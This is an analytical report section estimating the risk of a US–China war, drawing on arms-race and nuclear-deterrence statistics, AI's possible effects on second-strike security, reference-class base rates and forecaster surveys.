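Suppose $p$ is 0.5, $c$ is 0.1 and $c^n$ is 3. Conventional war is then worth 0.4. If a first strike has a 60% chance of success, it is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the state would never choose it. If the chance is 90%, the strike is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the state would be tempted. A first strike and a conventional war are worth the same when the chance is 85%. Above 85%, both governments know that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. Below 85%, a state that is unhappy with the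 status quo may decide to fight.

To test this, they looked at 624 dyad-years in which both states had nuclear weapons. They called a pair stable if each could deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a militarized dispute in 10% of years, compared with 4% for unstable pairs. A gap that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand if stability made no difference and every year were independent.

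With controls, their model put the increase at about 950%. The yearly chance of a dispute in an otherwise average pair rose from 0.05% to 0.5%, though the 95% intervals around both figures are wide and overlap. The finding held when they excluded pairs whose nuclear forces had developed mainly in response to each other, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, which makes it less likely that the result arose because quarrelsome rivals built secure arsenals in expectation of trouble. The direction of the result is therefore fairly credible, but the estimated size is not.

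According to Mitchell and Pickering, other studies also find that nuclear-armed pairs have many disputes. The 2005 study by Gibler and colleagues found more disputes, but no wars, between rivals that both had nuclear weapons. The higher number of disputes may be partly because most nuclear states are large powers with interests in many places, and such powers have more disputes anyway.

The model assumes that leaders choose nuclear war deliberately. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, assumes that they would not, but that a conventional war could turn nuclear by accident at any moment. If $p$ is the defender's chance of winning, $n$ the rate at which such accidents occur and $\alpha$ a constant that sets how fast wars end, the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

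$$\frac{n}{n+\frac{\alpha}{p(1-p)}}$$

Evenly matched armies fight longer, which gives accidents more time to happen. With $n$ at 0.2 and $\alpha$ at 1, the chance of an accident is 4.8% for an even fight and 1.8% if one side has a 90% chance of winning. Schram concludes that the nuclear era should have fewer conflicts, but that those that occur may be more aggressive, because a state that fights wants to finish quickly. He thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 with such force.

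In this model, unlike the other, a more accident-prone nuclear balance can make deterrence fail more often. One reason is that a defender who fears accidents may be less willing to fight, and a challenger can see that. Schram lists automated launch decisions as one factor that would raise $n$, so AI could increase the danger even if no one's arsenal became easier to destroy.

In both models, an AI buildup could cause disputes without causing a war. If an unstable pair of states had a dispute in 4% of years and 5% of those disputes became wars, its yearly risk of war would be 0.2%. A stable pair with a dispute in 10% of years, and with 1% of those disputes becoming wars, would have half that risk but two and a half times as many disputes.

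The historical evidence therefore suggests that the United States and China are more likely to have dangerous encounters between ships, aircraft and drones than to go to war. Cyberattacks and sabotage may follow the same pattern, but nobody has tested this because the dispute dataset would leave out most of them.

### The American and Chinese arsenals

By SIPRI's estimates, the US military stockpile fell from about 3,800 warheads in January 2020 to about 3,700 in January 2025, while China's grew from about 320 to about 600, or about 13% a year. If Diehl's 8% rule were applied to warheads, this would count as a one-sided buildup.

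China's nuclear arsenal is likely to keep growing. In 2022, the US Defense Department projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, well above what it had expected two years earlier (Avey 2023, *Just Like Yesterday?*). The department later projected more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States is replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers, and planning a much larger missile defence. The New START treaty, which capped deployed US and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, so the United States could also put stored warheads back on its missiles.

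Whether this balance is stable depends on the measure. Each country can reach the other with nuclear weapons, so the pair is stable by Kroenig and Trager's main test. It fails their stricter test, which requires each side to hold less than 75% of the combined warheads, because a side with 75% could aim three at each of its rival's. The United States holds about 86%. If China had 1,500 warheads and the United States still had 3,700, the American share would be 71% and the pair would pass.

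Judging by their evidence, that change would make nuclear war less tempting and lesser disputes more common. Some analysts expect AI to start having the opposite effect at about the same time.

### Whether AI could undo secure retaliation

AI could change nuclear deterrence, which this report has so far treated as a fixed condition that might make an AI buildup less dangerous. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI might find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile defence. They also expect new threats to the systems leaders use to command their forces.

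Submarines cause the most worry because they carry the weapons that are hardest to find. Navies expect a new submarine to serve for about 40 years, but if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, a decade would bring as much progress as a century at the old pace.

A successful first strike still has to destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, explains that the attacker would need to pinpoint all of them, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. If the rival had 100 launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all would be $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. At 99.9% each it would be 90%, which leaves about one chance in ten that a launcher survives and the attacker loses at least one city. Real failures would not be independent, since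 a decoy that fools one sensor may fool them all.

According to a summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a country can hide its launchers by moving them at night, sheltering them in tunnels or mixing them with decoys, and it can attack the satellites that look for them. Submarines are even harder to find because the ocean is vast and noisy.

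In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon makes the fullest case that deterrence would survive. He thinks governments could isolate command systems more strictly from outside networks and protect radio orders with printed tables of random codes. Any loss of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. If missile defences improved greatly, a state could overwhelm them with decoys and missiles that change course, or use undersea drones or bombs smuggled into the enemy's country in advance. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

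He also doubts that any leader could know a first strike would work. A strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together, so even a very capable AI would have no real test data for estimating the odds. He therefore thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely, even if AI made one somewhat more promising. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

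Fearon's case is weakest on timing, because a countermeasure protects a state only once it is in place. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a lead could then build what it needed for a first strike faster than its rival could respond. Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, adds that AI can change the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War rivals had many years to develop theories of deterrence and ways to communicate.

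But Fearon stresses that turning designs into working forces takes time. That delay would slow the attacker too, and a large network of new sensors or interceptors would be hard to hide during construction. His argument is stronger against attacks that need a lot of hardware than against attacks on command systems, which may need very little. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, argues that a large enough technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

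A first strike and missile defences also work together. Suppose China has 600 warheads, an attack destroys 90% of them, and missile defences stop 90% of the rest. Six would get through, or 15 if China had started with 1,500. Few leaders would accept the loss of even six cities, but Chinese planners can't be sure of that, and building more warheads is a simple way to be safer. AI progress could thus contribute to an ordinary nuclear buildup, which Fearon expects to be costly and to have its own dangers.

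### Three nuclear conditions compared

Theorists of the "nuclear revolution" predicted that a secure ability to retaliate would make arms racing largely pointless, since no number of extra weapons could bring victory. Avey reviews four recent books by scholars who dispute this. They agree that major war between nuclear-armed states is unlikely, but they show that such states, above all the United States, kept competing anyway. Two of them, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argue that nuclear stalemate is hard to reach and hard to maintain. If they are right, leaders worried about their ability to retaliate long before AI gave them a new reason to.

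This suggests separating three conditions that a simple division at 1945 runs together.

| Condition | What the record shows | Likely effect of an AI buildup |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | Buildups between rivals went with more wars | More disputes and a higher risk of war |
| Both sides trust their ability to retaliate | Many disputes, very few wars | More crises, with a small added risk of war |
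| Leaders believe that ability is eroding | Almost no comparable cases | Fewer provocations in calm times, but more danger in a crisis |

The last row rests more on theory than on data. Kroenig and Trager's unstable pairs had fewer disputes, but in many of those pairs one state had never been able to reach the other, and both had long known it. A state that is losing a protection it used to have may instead see reasons to act before the loss is complete, as in preventive war, or to keep its forces ready to fire at the first warning.

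Rendall and colleagues grant that Fearon may be right about countermeasures, but point out that unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to launch. Horowitz (2026) thinks that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", to help launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were killed. Rendall and colleagues expect such automation to appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

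Automation could also bypass deterrence. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than people can understand what is happening. Deterrence works because leaders fear what comes next and have time to stop. If the first exchanges are over before anyone in Beijing or Washington has made a decision, a secure arsenal will have done little to prevent them, though it might still persuade both governments to go no further.

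China has the smaller arsenal, so it has more reason to doubt that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. For now, the two countries seem closest to the second condition, with some features of the third. Chinese leaders would be more confident in their deterrent if the United States limited its missile defence and submarine tracking, or if China built more warheads. Evidence about stable pairs suggests that this confidence could also make them bolder around Taiwan.

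## Estimating from one case and few precedents

An obvious way to estimate the probability of war between the United States and China is to apply the historical rate of war for pairs of countries in the same category. This can give almost an even chance of war within ten years, but other defensible assumptions give 6%.

### Classifying the pair

Gibler and Miller's *Summary Statistics* (2023) for their corrected dispute file list 51 confrontation-years between the United States and China up to 2014, and only seven pairs of countries have more. A three-year confrontation counts three times, so 51 is not the number of disputes. But the two countries could have had fewer than six disputes only if the disputes lasted about ten years or more on average, so they easily meet the six-dispute threshold for a mature rivalry.

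That assumes the United States and China have had one continuous rivalry. *Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2010*, a list that Miller put online, splits it into two, one from 1949 to 1972 and one from 1996 onwards. *tss_rivalries*, the documentation for a newer list by Thompson, Sakuwa and Suhas (2021), adds that the United States now sees China as its main rival. If a coder restarts the count in 1996, only 19 years of dispute data are available, because the Correlates of War Project's coding ends in 2014. The pair might then fall into the early stage of a rivalry, in which arms races made no difference to the risk of war.

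The other categories are simpler. Both states are major powers, and both have had nuclear weapons since China's first test in 1964. They also fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Whether they are now in an arms race depends on the measure, and by the old 8% rule for military spending they are not.

### The few precedents

Very few other pairs share all these features. The table shows every pair of major powers on the rivalry lists in the years when both had nuclear weapons. It stops at 2020, when the newer list ends.

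| Rivals | Years | Length | Wars in the COW list |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union | 1949–89 | 40 | None |
| Soviet Union and China | 1964–89 | 25 | None, but border clashes in 1969 |
| United States and China | 1964–72 and 1996–2020 | 32 | None |
| United States and Russia | 2007–20 | 13 | None |
| Britain and Soviet Union | 1952–56 | 4 | None |

That makes 114 years in total, but only three governments account for almost all of them.

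Dropping the requirement for nuclear weapons adds many more pairs, but most of their wars were part of the two world wars. Seven of the rivalries on Miller's list ended in 1918 and nine in 1945. Seven of those nine involved Germany or Japan, whose defeat ended all seven at once.

Wars like these are not independent. Germany declared war on the United States in December 1941, four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Without that attack, the United States might not have gone to war with Japan that month, and quite possibly not with Germany either. A dataset of pairs counts these as two wars that each followed an arms race, although the second depended heavily on the first. The Korean War shows the same problem. In Gibler and Miller's file, three of the ten entries with the most recorded events are years in which Britain or Canada fought China in Korea.

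Statisticians can estimate how much information such groups contain. If $n$ cases fall into groups of $m$, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Suppose twelve pairs of rivals fought in the world wars, six in each, and the correlation is 0.8. The twelve are then worth 12 / (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 2.4 independent cases.

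### The ten-year calculation

In the 2011 study by Rider, Findley and Diehl, the yearly probability of war in mature rivalries was 0.0621 with a recent arms race and 0.0144 without one. If the probability in each year is $p$, the chance of at least one war in $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Over ten years, this gives about 47% with an arms race ($1-0.9379^{10}$) and about 14% without one ($1-0.9856^{10}$).

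The arithmetic is correct, but 47% is the chance of a US–China war only under three strong assumptions. The risk has to be the same every year, whether or not there is a crisis over Taiwan. A coder has to record a recent arms race in all ten years. The two countries also have to be a typical pair in the other respects the study measured.

The calculation also treats every mature rivalry as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that half of the pairs in an arms race have no risk of war and the other half have a yearly risk of 12.42%. The average is still 6.21%, but the chance that a randomly chosen pair fights within ten years falls from 47% to 37%. No pair has a 37% chance, because half have 0% and half have 73%. Radean and Beger (2025), in *Not so average after all*, warn against "policy by average effect" because the average may describe none of the cases when they differ widely or fall into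 separate groups.

### Checking the rates against the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for 40 years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and they never went to war. At a yearly risk of war of 6.21%, the chance of 40 peaceful years is $0.9379^{40}$, or about 8%. At 1.44%, it is about 56%. The peace was therefore about seven times as likely under the lower rate (a likelihood ratio of about 7).

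How much this should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. A person who thought the two rates equally likely should now put the probability of the higher one at about 12%. A person who was 80% sure of the higher rate should still put it at about 35%.

An outcome with an 8% chance is surprising but not extraordinary. *Where the Model Frequently Meets the Road* (Bennett, Braumoeller and Severini, 2026) notes that an event given a one-in-ten chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise says little about the model. The Cold War is also famous partly because the two sides never went to war with each other, so choosing it as the test case may bias the result. If a dozen rivalries each had an 8% chance of lasting 40 years without war, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. This objection is only partly fair, though, because the main reason for choosing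 the US–Soviet rivalry is that both states had nuclear weapons.

The likelihood ratio also assumes an arms race in all 40 years. By the usual measures of spending growth, some of those years would probably not count. If only half counted, the chance of peace would rise from 8% to 21%, and the ratio would fall from seven to less than three.

The case is even less useful for choosing between low rates. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives a 96% chance of 40 peaceful years, only 1.7 times the chance at 1.44%. So the Cold War is moderate evidence against applying the higher rate to nuclear-armed superpowers, but it can't show whether their ten-year risk is 14% or 1%.

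The absence of a US–Soviet war over 40 years also can't show when the danger was greatest. Suppose the risk of war was one in three in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and 1% in each of the other 39 years. The chance of avoiding war for all 40 years would be about 45%, the same as with a steady annual risk of 2%. If the risk between the United States and China followed the first pattern, most of the danger over the next decade would come from one or two crises, and an average annual rate would be a poor estimate of the risk in a crisis year.

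### How much the assumptions matter

The next table shows the ten-year figures under different assumptions. The 80% reduction for nuclear weapons is only an illustration, since no study has measured it.

| Assumption | War within ten years, with a race | Without a race |
|---|---|---|
| Published averages | 47% | 14% |
| Half the pairs have no risk, the rest twice the average | 37% | 13% |
| The race adds half as much risk as on average | 32% | 14% |
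| The race counts in only three of the ten years | 25% | 14% |
| Nuclear weapons cut every yearly risk by 80% | 12% | 3% |
| The same cut, and the race counts in only three years | 6% | 3% |

In the first row, the risk is more than three times as high with an arms race as without one. But the risk changes by a factor of almost eight down the first column, so an analyst who considers only whether there is a race misses the larger difference. Some of the gap between the columns probably reflects worse relations between racing states, so it doesn't measure how much an agreement to stop racing would reduce the risk.

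### The reference class problem

As a pair, the United States and China belong to many categories, each with its own rate of war. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. A common rule is to choose the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. Narrowness and reliability conflict here because the classes that most closely match this pair cover few years and include no wars.

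A class with no wars still sets an upper limit on the risk. If the yearly risk is $p$ and the years are independent, the chance of $n$ years without a war is $(1-p)^n$. The limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the 40 years of the US–Soviet rivalry, the limit is 3/40, or 7.5% a year. That is above 6.21%, so by this standard the Cold War alone doesn't rule out the higher rate.

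| Reference class | Record | Yearly risk | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature rivalries with a recent arms race | Average from the 2011 study | 6.2% | 47% |
| Mature rivalries without one | Average from the 2011 study | 1.4% | 14% |
| United States and China since the Korean War | No wars in 73 years | At most 4.1% | At most 34% |
| Major-power rivals with nuclear weapons | No wars in 114 years | At most 2.6% | At most 23% |
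| All pairs of nuclear-armed states | No wars in 624 dyad-years | At most 0.5% | At most 5% |

The last row has by far the tightest limit, but it includes many years of peace between friends such as the United States and Britain, which are weak evidence about rivals. The fourth row is a better match. It would rule out the 47% figure if its years were independent, but they are not, because the same governments appear repeatedly. If the 114 years contain only as much information as 57 independent ones, the ten-year limit rises from 23% to about 42%. Even if every year were independent, counting the Soviet–Chinese clashes of 1969 as a war would raise the limit from 23% to about a third.

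These figures are limits, not estimates. The fourth row is as consistent with a ten-year risk of 1% as with one of 20%. "At most 23%" reflects a shortage of evidence and is not a forecast of "about 23%".

### Significance and prediction

Arms race findings might be a poor guide to a single case, even with the right reference class. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, wrote that large studies of conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance on when conflict would start. They thought researchers paid too much attention to significance and too little to prediction. They studied civil wars, but the same problem arises with arms races.

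Even a weak relationship can be statistically significant if there are enough cases. To find out whether it improves prediction, one has to compare forecasts made with and without it.

In Miller's table of 2,324 confrontations, a link this strong between buildups and war would arise by chance about twice in 100,000 times if the two were unrelated. Yet someone who predicted war after every buildup and peace otherwise would miss 180 of the 200 wars and give 75 false alarms. They would be right 89% of the time, compared with 91% for someone who always predicted peace.

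Yes-or-no predictions are crude, so a fairer test uses probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting war as 1 and peace as 0, so a lower score is better. Giving every confrontation the average 8.6% chance of war would score 0.0787. Giving 21.1% to confrontations after a buildup and 8.1% to the rest would score 0.0780, which is less than 1% better. Both forecasts are tested on the same data that produced the percentages, so new cases would probably be harder to predict.

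That is why Ward and colleagues want researchers to test their models on cases that weren't used to build them. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (2013), by Ward and another group, describes a model that forecasts political conflict in individual countries month by month, up to six months ahead, and reports that it was about as accurate for the future as for the past. This test is possible because such conflict is frequent, whereas great-power wars are so rare that testing a model of them might require a century of new data.

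The arms race finding can still be useful even though it predicts poorly. Few confrontations follow a buildup, so knowing about buildups can't improve the average forecast much. But a government in a confrontation that does follow one has good reason to care about the higher risk.

### What forecasters and experts think

Another approach is to ask forecasters, who can weigh everything known about the pair, including things that no dataset records. Some of the most direct estimates come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events. In November 2025, 575 forecasters together gave a 15% chance of yes on the question *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021). That is about 1.8% a year, slightly above the historical rate for mature rivalries without an arms race.

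This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because forecasters often start from historical rates, so their estimate may not be independent. The forecast also changes a lot. In December 2024, Metaculus showed 9% on the same question, so the implied yearly risk had roughly doubled in eleven months.

Related forecasts are also inconsistent. Forecasters put the chance of war before 2050 at 15%, the same as before 2035, which would mean almost no risk between 2035 and 2050. In *US-China war before 2035?* (2024), the user will_aldred asked for the chance of war if the United States says it will use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, and if it does not. Forecasters gave about 5% for each. One of those conditions must hold, so the overall chance should also be about 5%, not 15%. Only 22 people answered that question and 60 answered the one about 2050, so part of the gap may come from who took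 part. Still, small changes in the question moved the answer by a factor of three, so the difference between 10% and 15% shouldn't be given much weight.

Surveys of specialists often measure whether they think a risk has risen or fallen rather than how large they think it is. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart et al., 2026) surveyed 79 former US officials and China experts in December 2025. Compared with a year earlier, 41% thought the risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher and 24% thought it was lower. These figures don't show the level of risk, since all 79 could have agreed that it was higher if they thought it had risen from 1% to 2%.

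Readers can also easily mistake a share of respondents for a probability. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed 447 people from 72 countries in late 2025, and 40% foresaw another world war within ten years, according to its summary, *Welcome to 2036*. If those 40% each thought the chance was 60% and everyone else thought it was 5%, the average estimate would be 27%. Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026) reports from the same survey that 70% expected a conflict over Taiwan, up from 65% a year earlier. That conflict need not involve the United States. The annual survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) avoids the confusion by sorting possible conflicts into tiers, but tiers can't be compared with a yearly rate.

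By October 2026, American officials sounded calmer than the respondents to these surveys. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. officials see Chinese attack before 2028 as increasingly unlikely* (2026) relays a Reuters report to that effect. A week later, the diplomat Michael DeSombre said investors were overestimating the chance of a conflict over Taiwan by 2027, according to Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026). Officials see intelligence that other forecasters lack, but they also have reasons to calm markets and say deterrence is working.

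Some specialists expect the danger to come later. Weng Lu-chung and Sun Taiyi interviewed 149 people for a book on how elites in Washington, Beijing and Taipei see the risk of war. The Americans expected no war before 2028 but a higher risk from 2028 to 2035, Taiwan's United Daily News reported in March 2026. If the Americans are right, a constant yearly rate is too high for the next year or two and too low after that. The Chinese interviewees thought war very unlikely and expected Beijing to avoid a large direct conflict with American forces. But Weng cautioned that only one person in Beijing makes the decision, and even well-placed people can only guess what he thinks.

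Nobody can yet check how well skilled forecasters or subject experts predict great-power wars, because none has happened for them to forecast. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study, compares the two groups and treats disagreement between them as a rough sign of how uncertain the forecasts are. At least some of them must be wrong when they disagree, but they may also share the same mistake when they agree.

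### Close study of one race

Historians can look for evidence of how an arms race affected particular decisions, which neither forecasts nor averages provide. Buildups could raise the risk of war on average even if a buildup played no part in a given war. Bennett and colleagues compare this to a medicine that helps most people although one patient is allergic to it. The trial's result and the doctor's judgment can both be right, because one concerns the average effect and the other concerns a single patient.

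The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is the usual example. In a dataset, it appears as a mutual buildup between rivals followed by war, but the sequence of events makes the connection less direct. By 1912 Germany was shifting spending toward its army, and the naval race had begun to ease. The war began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and Britain joined after Germany invaded Belgium.

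Bennett and colleagues describe David Waldner's scheme for deciding whether one event caused another in a single case. The researcher has to find an unbroken chain from cause to outcome, then rule out anything that could have produced both and any separate cause of the outcome. For the naval race, the first part of the chain is fairly strong, because the German fleet helped push Britain closer to France and Russia. The link from that alignment to the decisions of 1914 is weaker. German ambition could have produced both the fleet and the war, and the Balkan quarrel had little to do with battleships. The race probably made Britain more likely to join a war once one had started, but it is harder to show that the race started the war.

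The example also shows why the choice of buildup matters. German generals worried a great deal about Russia's growing army, which they expected to be much stronger by about 1917. The race on land, where one side expected to fall behind, might therefore be a better source of lessons about AI than the better-known race at sea.

The main weakness of this method is the choice of cases. People tend to compare the present to the Anglo-German naval race before 1914 because it ended in catastrophe. Britain and France also competed in building warships for much of the nineteenth century, but they settled their main disputes in 1904 without having fought each other since Napoleon. Studying only the German case would make naval races look more dangerous than they are. Even with both cases, a historian can show how a race might lead to war but can't estimate how often races do.

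### Combining a base rate with evidence about the case

One can use both kinds of evidence by starting from a historical rate, often called a base rate, and adjusting it for what is known about the pair. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{war is coming})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no war is coming})}$$

A 14% chance is odds of 0.14 to 0.86, or 0.16. If a piece of news is twice as likely when war is coming as when it isn't, the odds double to 0.33, which is a chance of 25%. If the news is half as likely, the chance falls to about 8%.

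The hard part is judging how likely the evidence is in each case. Swaine (2026), in *Will China and the United States Pursue Strategic Stability?*, sees a rising possibility of a severe crisis or conflict over Taiwan, because the understanding that kept the peace there is eroding. He also thinks that Beijing probably remains committed to peaceful unification over a long period, and that a near-term war is very unlikely. The first judgment would raise the odds and the second would lower them, but we have no historical data for estimating by how much.

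Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who starts from the rate for mature rivalries in an arms race has already allowed for the rivalry and the arming, so a new report that both countries are arming should change the estimate little. Reports can also share a source. Three independent warnings that each doubled the odds would raise a 14% chance to about 57%. If all three came from the same intelligence assessment, they should count as one warning, which would raise the chance to only about 25%.

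An analyst can also spread belief over several base rates instead of choosing one. Suppose the analyst gives equal weight to yearly war risks of 6.21%, 1.44% and 0.29%. The last is the lower historical rate, 1.44%, after the hypothetical 80% cut for nuclear weapons. The average chance of war over ten years is then 21%. If the US–Soviet pair faced the same yearly risk as the US–China pair does, the 40 peaceful years of the Cold War are strong evidence against the highest rate. Updating on them changes the weights to 5%, 37% and 58% and lowers the average to 9%.

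An analyst who started with a weight of 80% on the highest rate and 10% on each of the others would end up at 19% instead. The two analysts agree about the evidence and still differ by a factor of two. To settle that difference, they would have to argue about why they initially expected arms races between nuclear-armed rivals to be so dangerous or so harmless.
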